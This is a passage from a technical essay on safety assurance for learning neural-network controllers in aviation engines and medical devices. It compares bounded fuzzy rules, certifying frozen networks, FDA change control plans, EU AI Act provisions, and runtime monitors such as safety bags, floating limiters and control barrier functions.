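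Bell-shaped membership functions avoid the division by zero because they never reach zero, but this can make the problem harder to notice. Suppose both rules have bell curves with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. At 10 per cent engine speed, the first rule's membership is about four in a million and the second's is far smaller. After the division, the first rule's share is almost 100 per cent, and the controller commands about 22 units as if the rule had been written for this speed.

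Kosko recommends calculating the variance of a fuzzy system's output as well as the output itself, but the part of the variance that grows when the active rules' values differ does not reveal this problem. With rule values of 22 and 30, it is about 13 at 65 per cent, where two rules contribute substantially to the output. At 10 per cent, where one rule dominates, this part falls to about 0.0004, so it is smallest where the controller has the least basis for its output.

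The sum of the memberships before the division is a better warning. It is about 1.2 at 65 per cent with the bell curves, and close to zero at 10 per cent. A controller could switch to a simple fixed fuel schedule when the sum falls below a threshold. In 2003, Kurd and Kelly suggested something similar for faulty inputs, a "gating network" that receives data only from a validated part of the input space.

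Engineers can also look for gaps in the network's coverage of the input space before it enters service. *Developing artificial neural networks for safety critical systems* lists poor coverage among the faults that hazard analysis can identify, and proposes guiding further training towards the gaps. A program can check coverage of a single input by going through its range in small steps. With several inputs, a self-organising map tends to leave gaps where data are rare, because its units gather where data are common, and an emergency may produce inputs in those gaps. A full grid of rules would leave no gaps, but the number of rules grows very quickly as inputs are added.

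### Wrong outputs within the limits

The limits restrict how wrong an output can be, but the network can still make mistakes within them. If the engine needs 22.5 units at 65 per cent and the controller commands 26, it delivers about 16 per cent too much fuel without breaking any constraint. Whether this matters depends on how carefully the engineers chose the limits. They could narrow the range to reduce the possible error, but then the network could not learn to supply 26 units if a worn engine later needed them.

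Limits can also be correct at the centre of every rule but wrong in between. Suppose the engine surges more easily at 70 per cent than at speeds on either side, and can safely take at most 27 units of fuel there. Both rules have correct limits, but their average allows 28.5 units at 70 per cent. The engineers could bring the average down to 27 by lowering the second rule's upper limit from 33 to 30, but they would give up three units that are safe at 80 per cent.

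The engineers could instead add a rule at 70 per cent with its own limits, say 24 to 27. This solves the problem at that speed but allows a steeper response above it. The output could now rise from 24 at 70 per cent to 33 at 80, a slope of 0.9, so the engineers would have to check the slope again. A network that added such a rule by itself in service would change the assumptions of the analysis, which is a good reason for the York lifecycle to forbid new rules at that stage.

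The hazard may also depend on something outside the controller. Kurd and colleagues point out that engineers cannot consider each adaptive controller in isolation. Besides the fuel flow, their proposed system adjusts the nozzle and the inlet guide vanes, which match the air from the fan to the high-pressure compressor. An engine might tolerate the highest permitted fuel flow or an extreme vane angle when the other is normal, but surge when both are at their limits, even though each controller satisfies its own constraints.

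### The gas-turbine study

Kurd and Kelly (2005), in *Using Safety Critical Artificial Neural Networks in Gas Turbine Aero-Engine Control*, applied the whole York lifecycle to SCANN for aircraft engine control. They ran it on a computer model of a gas turbine, using their own simulation tool, and present the results as illustrations of its benefits and safety. They report that it can adapt to changes such as engine degradation and is more cost-efficient than conventional approaches.

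Engine wear is a sensible test for learning in service. Kurd and colleagues explain that conventional engine control already allows for the wear engineers expect between services. However, a fixed schedule has to suit both new and worn engines, whereas a learning controller can adapt to each engine's condition. In their illustration, a new engine might need 23 units of fuel at 65 per cent speed and a worn one 25. Both figures are within the limits, so the network could adjust without a new hazard analysis.

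Kurd and colleagues cite earlier work by others that used fuzzy rules to control an engine's fuel flow, guide vanes and nozzle. Those rules achieved better performance than conventional schedules, such as more thrust. The work found good sets of rules with a genetic algorithm, a search that repeatedly combines and varies the best candidates. Kurd and colleagues object that this earlier work gave little or no assurance against hazards such as a sudden jump in the output. They added the hazard analysis and the constraints.

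The study shows that the York group could use its method to build a controller that works in simulation. It is weaker evidence that the controller would be safe on a real engine. The weighted-average result establishes without simulation that the output stays within the chosen limits, so a simulation is useful for testing whether those limits prevent surge and overheating. That test requires a model that reproduces both accurately, and Kurd and colleagues warn in their 2009 paper that even very small changes in a system can significantly affect the accuracy of any model of it.

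### The scaling objection

The examples so far use engine speed as the only input. A practical controller might also use thrust demand, turbine temperature and intake air temperature. If engineers divide each of these four inputs into five fuzzy sets, from very low to very high, and write a rule for every combination, they need 5⁴ = 625 rules. Each rule has a lower and an upper limit, so there are 1,250 bounds.

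| Inputs, with five fuzzy sets each | Rules | Bounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 10 |
| 2 | 25 | 50 |
| 3 | 125 | 250 |
| 4 | 625 | 1,250 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 6,250 |
| 6 | 15,625 | 31,250 |

Kosko calls this "exponential rule explosion" and says it severely limits the number of inputs fuzzy systems can have. It affects training as well as safety analysis. He reports that tuning a system with just four independent inputs is often intractable in practice. A learning controller would also need data near each of its 625 rules, since a rule with no nearby samples keeps the initial value the engineers gave it.

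The York group reached a similar conclusion about safety analysis. In 2009 it admitted that such bounds are impractical for engineers to determine on controllers with several inputs, citing Kurd's 2005 doctoral thesis. The group therefore knew of the problem in the year of the gas-turbine study.

The bounds are numerous, and many are also hard to justify. If an engineer could justify one bound in 15 minutes, 1,250 bounds would take about eight working weeks, which is feasible for an aircraft engine. With six inputs, the work would take nearly four years. But 15 minutes is optimistic, because many of the combinations are obscure. An engineer may have a good idea of how much fuel is safe at cruising speed in cold air, but she is much less likely to know the safe amount for low speed, high demand, a hot turbine and warm air, and there may be no test data for those conditions.

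She could have a computer find the bounds. For each rule, a program would run an engine model with more and more fuel until the surge margin became too small or the turbine too hot, then set the limit below that point. It would also have to check conditions between the centres of the rules, as the example at 70 per cent showed. A computer can easily search 625 regions, and this seems the most promising answer to the objection. But the safety argument would then depend heavily on the engine model, and the developer would have to convince the authority that the model was accurate in the rare conditions for which engineers have little data.

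Engineers could also use fewer rules. Kosko explains that the best places for a small number of rules are the function's peaks and troughs. He also describes Watkins's result that two rules can exactly represent any bounded, non-constant function. But the designer has to build the function's formula into the conditions of the rules, and a developer who already knew the formula would not need a network to learn it. Two rules would also give a very loose safety guarantee. If their values are the function's minimum and maximum, the weighted average ensures only that the output lies between them, unless the engineers also fix the membership functions. To get a guarantee for each region of the input space, engineers would need to set limits for each one.

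Kosko's remedy is to replace individual rules with "meta-rules", which are waves spread over a continuous range of rules. The number of meta-rules tends to grow only in proportion to the number of waves. The system estimates each output from a random sample of rules. In his sine-curve example, the estimate improves slowly as the sample grows from 100 to 10,000 draws for each input. This could make large fuzzy systems easier to tune. For a safety case, an engineer would still have to show which limits on a meta-rule keep all the rules beneath it safe. The random sampling would also need careful treatment because the York criteria require repeatable behaviour.

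Engineers can sometimes split a controller into smaller ones. Two controllers with two inputs each would need 50 rules and 100 bounds in total, instead of the 625 and 1,250 needed for a single four-input controller. This works well if the two parts affect the engine separately. If they interact, as fuel flow and guide vanes do, splitting the controller still reduces the work on individual bounds, but the engineers also have to analyse the combinations.

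The York group itself turned to a system that would find new bounds and controller settings during operation. In the group's 2009 paper, Kurd and colleagues thank a Rolls-Royce specialist for advice on engines and use a model of a Rolls-Royce engine, but they present SCANN as earlier research and do not mention a certified version or one in service. The published case for SCANN is based on simulation. The paper has 12 citations in Scopus, but citation counts are a poor guide to industrial use because engine makers seldom publish the details of their control software.

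## Certifying a fixed network and approving its later changes

The simplest way to keep a hazard analysis valid is to stop the network from changing. Engineers train it, freeze its weights and submit that exact version for approval. If they later retrain it, the new version needs its own approval. Aviation authorities currently take this approach. The US medical device regulator also approves some later changes in advance.

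### The case for freezing the weights

Test results apply only to the network that engineers tested, so they still apply in service if the weights stay fixed. Retraining can alter any of the weights, and as the invented fuel unit showed, one new sample can change the response to an input that nobody meant to affect.

Freezing a network also keeps it identical across a fleet. Suppose 300 aircraft carry the same network and it makes an error on one of them. Investigators can replay the inputs on the ground, reproduce the error and warn the operators of the other 299. If each network learned from its own flights, the networks would differ, and investigators could not tell from one how the others would respond. To reproduce the error, they would also need a record of the weights at the moment it occurred.

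A fixed network can still be wrong, and its surroundings can change, as when a camera ages or new types of aircraft appear. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) suggests asking developers how they will detect declining performance and shifts in the data after deployment.

A retrained network can be treated as a new version without certifying the whole aircraft again. Aviation rules already separate minor design changes from major ones, and in Europe an approved design organisation can approve many minor changes itself. Retraining is hard to classify because it may shift thousands of responses slightly, whereas an engineer who edits a line of conventional code can usually trace which functions use it. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) lists retraining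 after an aircraft type has its certificate among the topics not yet addressed in a joint project between EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops autonomous flight software.

### Aviation rules as of October 2026

EASA has published guidance on machine learning but has not finished turning it into rules. Issue 02 of its concept paper, from March 2024, covers Level 1 systems, which assist a person, and Level 2 systems, which can take decisions or actions automatically under human oversight. EASA does not regard the paper as definitive guidance, but developers can use it to prepare for approval until formal rules exist. The paper covers only models that developers train offline and freeze before approval, so it does not cover learning in service.

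EASA also observes in Issue 02 that aviation's safety standards are pushing some applicants back towards knowledge-based methods, which use explicit rules or logic. It uses the term "hybrid AI" for combinations of these methods with machine learning, and the term would fit the York group's networks.

EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 in June and invited comments until 12 August. It adds symbolic AI, another name for the knowledge-based methods, and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. It also adds Level 3, where a human may be remote or absent during operation. These additions do not imply that a system may learn in service, since a developer can do all the reinforcement learning in a simulator and then freeze the result.

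EASA began formal rulemaking on 10 November 2025 with Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 and two kinds of learning: supervised, from examples labelled with the desired output, and unsupervised, from unlabelled data. Either kind could in principle continue in service, so this scope does not settle whether a network may keep learning after certification. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not yet responded to them. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

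Industry is writing its own standard. SAE International and EUROCAE, a European body that develops standards for aviation equipment, formed a joint committee in 2019. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) set out what a new standard would need in order to accommodate machine learning. The committee is drafting development and assurance guidelines, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. The first issue covers models trained offline. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish the guidelines in June 2026, but EUROCAE has also listed a target of 31 December 2026.

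In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance, the FAA draws the clearest line between "learned" systems, which finish learning before they enter service, and "learning" systems, which continue to change in operation. It treats them as different assurance problems. A frozen network is a learned system, and the York network is a learning one even though its rules have fixed limits. NASA Langley Research Center and Honeywell had already studied the harder problem for the FAA, examining what assurance adaptive systems would need under DO-178B and DO-178C, the standards for airborne software.

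The roadmap is only a plan, and EASA's proposals are not final. But all the guidance ready to use assumes a network that has stopped learning, so a developer who wanted to certify the York network for an airliner would have to negotiate the basis for approval with the authority case by case.

### EASA's W and York's W

EASA and Daedalean also describe development as a W, which can be confused with the York lifecycle. Engineers start with requirements, then collect and label data, choose the type of network and the measures of success, and train the network at the first low point of the W. They evaluate it on separate test data at the middle peak.

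On the second downward stroke, the engineers convert the network to run on the aircraft's hardware, which usually differs from the computers used for training. On the upward stroke, they check that the network's speed, memory use and accuracy still meet the requirements. Separately, they check that they used the data correctly and that the data represent the conditions in the requirements.

The York W has learning at both low points, and the second round of learning may continue in service. In EASA's version, the network has finished learning by the middle of the W, and engineers use the second half to ensure that conversion has not degraded it. At the middle peak, York's engineers extract rules from the network and analyse each one for hazards, while EASA's engineers measure performance and look for failure cases to pass to the safety assessment. Cima and colleagues also survey ways to explain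 individual outputs, but their process does not depend on translating the whole network into rules.

### Hazards of a traffic detector

Cima and colleagues apply functional hazard analysis to a system that detects other aircraft with cameras. A neural network marks possible aircraft in each image, and a conventional algorithm links these detections into tracks. They analyze two uses of the system, advising a pilot and serving an aircraft that flies itself.

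The table condenses their main results. A "threat" is another aircraft on a collision course.

| Failure | Advice to a pilot | Autonomous aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| System stops working and gives a warning, no threat | Minor | Minor |
| System stops working and gives a warning, threat present | Minor | Hazardous |
| System stops working without a warning, no threat | Major | Hazardous |
| System stops working without a warning, threat present | Hazardous | Catastrophic |
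| System gives wrong information, and the error is detected | Minor | Hazardous |
| System gives wrong information, and the error is not detected | Major, or hazardous with a threat | Catastrophic |

The same network could serve in both columns. The severity changes because a pilot may see the other aircraft, while an autonomous aircraft may have only the network to rely on. A silent failure of the autonomous system is hazardous even with no other aircraft nearby, because the arrival of one could then lead to a catastrophe. A false detection can also be catastrophic, because the aircraft might pitch down near the ground to avoid traffic that isn't there.

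The lower gradings for the advisory system depend on pilots staying as alert to traffic as they would be without it, which is questionable. EASA warns that operators may trust an AI system too much, and a pilot who has watched the detector work for a thousand hours may look out of the window less often. If so, a silent failure would be more dangerous than the table shows, and the designers would need a more reliable system or a better warning.

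To turn these gradings into requirements on the network, engineers have to work out how errors in single images can make the whole function fail. Suppose the network misses an approaching aircraft in 10 per cent of images and the tracker needs at least one detection in six images to raise an alert in time. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing all six is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. But if the misses tend to occur together, for example because the aircraft is hard to see against a dark hillside, the network may miss it in every image, and the chance of no alert could be close to one in ten.

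Cima and colleagues distinguish isolated errors, which may disappear when a single pixel changes, from errors in regions with little training data, which are likely to persist from one image to the next. A requirement that limited only the average miss rate would not separate the two. The researchers therefore want engineers to check performance on subsets of the operating conditions, so that a good average does not hide a weak region.

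### From a flight recorder's power supply to training data

*Assurance of Machine Learning-Based Aerospace Systems* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2023) traces the chain from hazard to network in more detail. The work, done at GE with FAA funding, uses the example of a backup power supply that keeps an aircraft's flight data recorder running for ten minutes after the main power fails. Two neural networks estimate the condition of its battery. One estimates charge, so that the system can recharge the battery when it falls to 30 per cent. The other estimates health, meaning capacity relative to a new battery, so that the system can signal for a replacement when it falls to 70 per cent. Accurate estimates would avoid unnecessary charging cycles and maintenance.

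The hazard analysis treats the power supply as a single unit whose one function is to power the recorder. It finds two failure conditions: the unit cannot provide backup power, or provides it when it isn't needed. Both are minor, because the aircraft can fly without a recorder. The unit therefore needs only level D assurance, the lowest of the four levels that apply to functions with a safety effect.

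Neither the analysis so far nor the requirements on the power supply involve a neural network. One requirement is that the unit must signal for maintenance when its battery needs replacing. At the next level down, the engineers require the battery monitor to give this signal when battery health is below 70 per cent, with a tolerance of one percentage point. They link this requirement to the loss of backup power. They specify only after this that a neural network will estimate battery health.

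Choosing a network added requirements for its data. Training examples have to cover the whole operating range, because otherwise the network must extrapolate, and gaps within the range could make it inaccurate. The engineers also need to keep the data under version control, as they do source code.

The training data show why such requirements matter. Paul and colleagues used NASA measurements of four lithium-ion batteries, training the health network on three and testing it on the fourth. They report that NASA stopped cycling the batteries once capacity had faded by 30 per cent, which is also the point at which the network has to recommend a replacement. The network would therefore have few examples of batteries past that threshold. Testing on one battery is also limited evidence for a network that may have to judge thousands.

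In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) study a hypothetical system that steers an aircraft to the runway centre line after touchdown. This is a harder test of the method than a recorder's power supply. Neural networks use images from three cameras to estimate the aircraft's sideways distance from the line and its heading relative to it, and the flight management system and autopilot use the estimates to steer. For research purposes, the engineers assume level A, which applies where failure could be catastrophic.

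Paul and colleagues assess failures of the complete system, of the part that interprets the images, and of the network itself. They then argue that the product has three "overarching properties", which the FAA and NASA are considering as an alternative basis for approval. Intent means that the specified behaviour is what people need, and correctness means that the product behaves as specified. Innocuity means that anything else the product does has no unacceptable effect on safety. Innocuity is the hardest to show for a network, because training can produce behaviour that nobody specified. They consider only networks trained by supervised learning and say the method needs further work before it is robust and practical.

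The aviation projects extend the analysis below the aircraft level but stop at requirements on the network's performance and data. The York method also covers how each rule inside the network could fail. The aviation approach is much easier to apply to a large image network, which has no short list of rules to examine. Retraining also leaves the hazards and their severity unchanged, so engineers can keep the upper part of the analysis and repeat only the work that shows the new network meets its requirements.

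### The FDA's predetermined change control plan

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a manufacturer get some later changes to a device approved in advance. Citeline's *Full Speed Ahead* explains that the manufacturer can file a plan of expected changes with its first submission for the device. Innolitics, a consultancy for medical device software, traces the idea to a 2019 FDA discussion paper. Congress gave the agency explicit authority for such plans in December 2022. The National Law Review reports that the FDA issued guidance for AI-enabled devices in December 2024 and the final version on 18 August 2025.

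In February 2020 the FDA had already authorised Caption Guidance, software that helps users take ultrasound images of the heart, along with a plan for future modifications.

A predetermined change control plan has three parts. We illustrate their contents with a hypothetical device, software that looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays and tells the radiologist which images to read first.

The description of modifications lists what the developer intends to change. An entry such as "retrain the network on images from scanner B so that it detects collapsed lungs on them as reliably as on images from scanner A" would be better than "improve accuracy", which is too vague. The changes must generally keep the device within its intended use, so the developer could not use this plan to start diagnosing lung cancer. The description must also state whether people or software will implement each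 change and whether all devices will receive the same change.

The modification protocol explains how the developer will make and check each change. It covers data collection, retraining, performance tests and release. The developer has to set the pass marks in advance, and a version that fails them is not used.

A sound protocol would set a separate pass mark for each scanner, because an overall mark can hide poor performance on one of them. Suppose the test set contains 1,000 collapsed lungs, 900 on images from scanner A and 100 on images from scanner B. The retrained network finds 855 of those from scanner A and 60 of those from scanner B, or 915 in total. It passes an overall requirement of 90 per cent, yet it misses 40 per cent of cases on scanner B, the scanner that the change was supposed to support.

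The impact assessment compares the modified device with the original and weighs the benefits and risks of each change. It must also cover how the changes affect one another and their combined effect. For example, a developer might plan to support scanner B and, separately, to reduce false alarms. Each change could pass its own test, but a network with fewer false alarms might also be less likely to flag problems in the unfamiliar images from scanner B. The York method has a similar problem when learning changes two fuel rules at once, but the device developer can at least test the combined version before releasing it.

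Test results become less reliable when a developer reuses the same data to check repeated updates. Cima and colleagues point out that engineers can evaluate several models on the same test set only under careful control, because otherwise the results no longer measure how well a network generalises. Suppose a developer tests 20 retrained networks that all fall slightly below the required standard, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of passing by luck. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. A plan that permits frequent updates therefore needs a supply of new test cases or a limit on how often the developer can reuse the old ones.

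### Automatic and site-specific updates

The FDA's approach can cover automatic updates, which brings it closer to learning in service. Software could collect new X-rays, retrain the network, run the agreed tests and install the new version if it passes. The tests then have to catch every problem that an engineer might have noticed. The software also needs correct answers for the new X-rays, usually from radiologists. If it used the network's own outputs as answers, it would train the network to repeat its mistakes.

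A plan can also cover updates that differ from site to site, though this gives up much of the uniformity of a fixed network. A hospital whose scanner produces unusually dark images might get a version trained partly on its own patients' data. If 40 hospitals each receive three local updates a year, the developer must track 120 new versions a year, and an error reported by one hospital may not exist at the others.

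Local test data are often scarce as well. A small hospital might have only 20 confirmed cases of collapsed lung. If the new version detects 19 of them, its measured detection rate is 95 per cent, but the usual 95 per cent confidence interval extends down to about 75 per cent. The developer could narrow the interval by adding cases from other hospitals, but these would provide less information about the scanner that made a local version necessary.

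### The European rule on changes fixed in advance

Article 43(4) of the EU's AI Act contains a similar idea. A provider of a high-risk AI system must put it through a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements, and must repeat the assessment after any substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn in service, changes to the system and its performance do not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. That documentation must also explain the technical measures that will keep the system in compliance.

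The article explicitly covers learning in service, so it comes closer to the York proposal than the aviation guidance does. A provider could try to describe the permitted changes as a set of numerical bounds and present the software that enforces them as the technical measure. The Act doesn't say how precise the description must be. "No rule's fuel value will leave its stated range" would be far more useful to an assessor than "The network will adapt to engine wear", which describes a change in advance but supports almost no conclusions about how the engine might behave.

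The rule will take time to have any effect. According to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus has changed when the obligations for high-risk systems apply. They now start on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws.

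Most of the Act does not apply directly to certified aircraft. Article 108 amends the EU's main aviation law so that future aviation rules take account of the Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems, which is why EASA issued NPA 2025-07. EASA therefore has to consider the requirement for developers to control feedback loops, in which a system that keeps learning in service produces biased outputs that influence its later inputs. It does not have to adopt the exception in Article 43(4) for changes fixed in advance, because that article is not one of the technical requirements.

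### A version, a procedure or a set of behaviours

These approaches differ in what the authority approves. For example, the fuel rule from the SCANN example commands 22 units at 60 per cent engine speed, and its safe range is 20 to 24. The engine then wears and needs 23 units.

| Approach | What the authority approves | How the value moves from 22 to 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed network | One version, with the value at 22 | The developer retrains the network and gets the new version approved |
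| FDA-style plan | Described changes and a procedure for testing them | The developer or its software retrains the network, runs the agreed tests and installs it if it passes |
| AI Act, Article 43(4) | Described changes and measures to keep the system in compliance | The network learns the new value, if the documentation covers such a change |
| York method | Every behaviour within the bounds | The network learns the new value, and software checks only that it stays between 20 and 24 |

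A fixed version requires the least foresight because the authority judges a network that already exists. With a plan, the developer has to predict which changes will be useful and which tests would expose a bad one, but each new version still goes through those tests before release. The York method requires the most foresight because no one tests the engine with the value at 23 before it takes effect. The original analysis must already have shown that 23 is safe in combination with everything else the network may have learned. How far anyone can prove that is a separate question.

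A developer could combine the approaches by making the York bounds one of the pass marks in an FDA-style plan. An update would then have to stay between 20 and 24 and also pass a simulated surge test, which would catch some errors in the bounds themselves. The network could no longer adapt immediately, but engine wear is gradual enough that a weekly or monthly update would probably be sufficient.

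A fixed network does not improve between versions, and each new version takes time to approve even when it corrects a known fault. In one example from Cima and colleagues, Daedalean's detector consistently mistook traffic cones for helicopters. Adding pictures of cones to the training data could correct this, but the retrained network might then overlook a real helicopter that it used to detect. The developer therefore has to repeat the tests for aircraft as well as cones.

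Delay in correcting a fault can have a large effect across a fleet. Suppose a fault appears once in every 10,000 flight hours and the fleet flies 50,000 hours a month. If the developer needs six months to retrain the network and get it approved, the fault will appear about 30 times before the correction arrives. If a plan reduces the delay to one month, the fault will appear about five times.

The plan saves those five months only if it covers the fault. A developer whose plan covered new cameras but not traffic cones would have to apply for a new approval or an amended plan. Writing and defending the plan also takes work at the start, some of it on changes the developer may never make. And if a test in the protocol is too weak, bad updates can pass it repeatedly before anyone notices.

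The York network could correct some faults within minutes, provided that the right behaviour lies within its bounds and it receives suitable examples. For example, with an upper limit of 24 units, it could adapt to a worn engine that needs 23. If the engine needs 25, the network stops at 24, and the engineers have to repeat the hazard analysis and obtain approval for a wider range. They also have to repeat the analysis and obtain approval if the bounds themselves are wrong. If 24 units turn out to cause surge in rare conditions, learning cannot lower the limit and may even move the network's output towards it.

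An operator who cannot wait for a correction can switch the function off. For a traffic detector that advises a pilot, Cima and colleagues grade the loss of the function as minor if the crew knows about it. An engine controller has to keep running, so its operator needs a safe older version or an independent backup while engineers work on the fault.

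## Monitors and limits placed outside the network

An independent backup can cover for a network that is out of service. If the backup can always keep the engine out of danger, engineers may not even need to know what the network has learned.

The argument starts from the top-level hazard analysis, which defines unsafe states of the engine, such as an overheated turbine or a compressor close to surge, without referring to the network's weights or rules. Engineers can therefore build a small conventional component that measures the engine's state and blocks any command that would make it unsafe. They can specify this component in full and verify it like other safety-critical software, without examining the network's internals. Because the component checks the command and the engine, its protection extends to inputs that were not in the training data and to changes the network learns in service.

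The approach also looks like much less work. A SCANN controller with four inputs needs 1,250 bounds, while a limit on turbine temperature is a single number. Engineers could replace the network with a better one and keep most of the safety argument.

### The safety bag

The safety bag that IEC 61508 recommends is a component of this kind. In the fuel controller, it would receive each command the network computes, say 26 units of fuel, along with readings from its own temperature and speed sensors. It would test these against a few invariants, conditions that must always hold, such as "never add fuel while either probe reads above 900 °C". If every invariant holds, the command goes to the fuel valve; otherwise, the safety bag blocks it and sends a safe value instead.

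The safety bag can be much simpler than the network because it does not check whether 26 units is a good command.

Risknowlogy's *Diverse Monitor Techniques in Functional Safety*, a consultancy's guide, describes a closely related technique under the same standard. The monitor has a separate specification and uses a different programming language and tools from the main controller, so one mistake is less likely to affect both. It can run on the same computer if it has its own partition. Risknowlogy considers it a credible safeguard for safety integrity levels 2 to 4, whereas the standard allowed networks only at level 1.

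Railways used differently designed channels long before modern neural networks. *The ELEKTRA railway signalling system* (Kantz and Koza, 1995) describes an Austrian interlocking system that prevents conflicting train movements and has two channels based on design diversity.

### Limits on a command and its rate of change

The simplest invariant is a fixed range for the output. In the SCANN example, the engine needed up to 33 units at 80 per cent speed but could safely take only 24 at 60 per cent. A single outer limit of 33 would allow a dangerous command at 60 per cent speed. Engineers could make the limit depend on engine speed, air temperature and other conditions, but the outer component would gradually accumulate the large table of bounds it was meant to avoid.

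A rate limit restricts how fast the command can change. At three units per second, a faulty jump from 22 to 33 units would take nearly four seconds, which gives other protections time to act. But a pilot who abandons a landing may need the same 11-unit increase immediately, and the limit would delay it too.

In the 2000s, NASA engineers tested learning networks on a modified F-15 fighter. In *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, Larson, Burken and colleagues (2009) were most concerned about a "hardover", a sudden and sustained command that would push a control surface to an extreme position. They wanted to stop this without slowing the network's ordinary corrections.

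The floating limiter puts a moving window around each network command. Inside the window, the command can change as fast as the actuators allow. The window drifts slowly towards the command to centre on it, so a command that keeps going in one direction reaches the edge. The limiter then holds the command to the window's rate of drift, starts a timer and signals the network to stop learning. If the command stays at the edge until the timer runs out, the limiter disconnects the network and the aircraft returns to its conventional control laws.

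Before any simulated failure, the window for pitch commands drifted at 1 degree per second cubed (the network commanded angular acceleration, and this is its rate of change), and the timer ran for 0.1 seconds. The edge could move by only 0.1 degrees per second squared before the network lost control, out of an overall range of 300 degrees per second squared. Failures required much larger commands, so the engineers raised the drift rate to between 50 and 90 degrees per second cubed for most of the jammed-surface tests.

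The signal to stop learning matters because a limiter can create misleading training data. If the limiter holds the command at 24 units when the network would raise it to 26, the error persists, and an ordinary learning algorithm will keep increasing the weights. The network could then overreact when the limiter releases the command.

The settings also depended on the kind and size of the failure, which NASA's engineers knew because they had chosen the failures. A limiter on an aircraft with real damage would need another way to set how far the window opens.

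### Switching to a backup in time

Run-time assurance generalises the idea. A high-performance controller, which could be a learning network, operates the system while a monitor tracks the system's state. If the system gets too close to danger, a switch transfers control to a simpler backup that engineers have verified.

The monitor has to act while the backup can still keep the system safe. Let R be the set of states from which the backup can do this, and let d be the total delay before the backup takes effect. The network may stay in control only if every state it could bring about within time d lies in R. It is not enough for the present state to be safe, or for the network to be able to recover from it.

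One of NASA's monitors failed this test. It disconnected the network when the aircraft left a set range of angles, speeds and accelerations. In what was apparently a simulation, Larson and colleagues commanded a pitch hardover. The monitor tripped at 6 g, six times the acceleration of gravity, but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g. In a similar roll test, the sideways acceleration stayed just within its limit, so the monitor never tripped, but the engineers judged that response unacceptable too. They then added the floating limiter, which acts on the command before the aircraft responds. It kept the peak to about 2.3 g.

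For a turbine, suppose the temperature must never exceed 900 °C and can rise by at most 40 °C per second. The monitor and valve take half a second to cut the fuel, after which the metal warms by up to another 15 °C. The switching threshold must be no higher than

900 − (40 × 0.5) − 15 = 865 °C

A threshold of 890 °C would allow a peak of 925 °C. The drawback of the 865 °C threshold is that the network can never use temperatures between 865 and 900 °C, even when the engine could run there safely. A rate limit on the fuel command would slow the heating and so allow a higher threshold.

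### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function corrects the network's commands gradually, without waiting for an emergency and then switching. It is a formula h that measures how much margin remains. It is zero or positive inside the safe set and negative outside. In a system that moves in steps, the basic requirement is

h(next state) − h(present state) ≥ −γ(h(present state))

where γ is an increasing function that is zero at zero and always smaller than its argument when that argument is positive. If γ(h) = 0.2h, each step can use up at most a fifth of the remaining margin. A system that starts with a positive margin therefore never reaches zero.

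For the turbine, let h be 900 minus the temperature, and ignore the delayed warming for now. Suppose 22 units of fuel keep the temperature steady and each extra unit raises it by 2 °C per step. At 880 °C the margin h is 20 °C, so the next step may add at most 4 °C. If the network commands 26 units, which would add 8 °C, a filter can reduce the command to 24. At 890 °C it would allow only 23. Far from the limit, it would not change the network's commands.

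The word "control" in the name means that the controller must always have at least one permitted command that satisfies the inequality. If warming is delayed, 900 minus the temperature might not qualify as h, because at 899 °C the temperature could still pass 900 °C even after a complete fuel cut. The formula would also have to include the heat that has not yet raised the temperature, so finding a valid h is often the difficult part.

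The guarantee also depends on predicting the next state accurately. Suppose worn parts add 1 °C per step that the model leaves out, and the network keeps commanding as much fuel as the filter permits. The margin then changes from h to 0.8h − 1 at each step. Starting at 20, it falls to 15, 11 and 7.8, and becomes negative on the eighth step, even though the filter's inequality was satisfied at every step under its own model.

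In *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees*, Strong, Bridgeman and colleagues (2026) try to remove the need for a model by learning the barrier function and the safe set from examples, each made up of a state, a command and the state that followed. They divide the space of states into triangles, or their equivalents in higher dimensions, with sampled states at the corners. The barrier function is linear on each triangle, which makes it equivalent to a common type of neural network.

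The method imposes the safety condition at every corner of each triangle with an extra margin b × L × c. The factor b bounds the slope of the barrier function, L bounds how much the next state can change when the present state and command change, and c measures the size of the triangle, including differences between the commands at its corners. This margin is large enough to guarantee that the condition holds everywhere inside the triangle, including at states that nobody sampled, whereas many learning methods give only a probability that it holds at such states.

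The guarantee requires a known value of L that is not too low. Engineers can estimate L from data, but the data may miss a region where the engine responds unusually sharply, such as the onset of surge. Strong and colleagues demonstrated the method on systems with two state variables. A regular grid with 50 samples per variable has 2,500 points in two dimensions and about 15.6 billion in six. Their method can reduce this number by sampling densely only where necessary, but the demonstrations don't show how well it would work on an aircraft engine.

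### What happened on NASA's F-15

The F-15 programme flew learning networks with limits placed outside them. According to SpaceNews, its first system combined a network trained in advance with a component that learned online and stored updates to that network. The second system corrected the aircraft's response directly. Its three small networks, for roll, pitch and yaw, adjusted their weights every 0.0125 seconds to reduce the difference between the aircraft's motion and the motion the pilot's commands should have produced.

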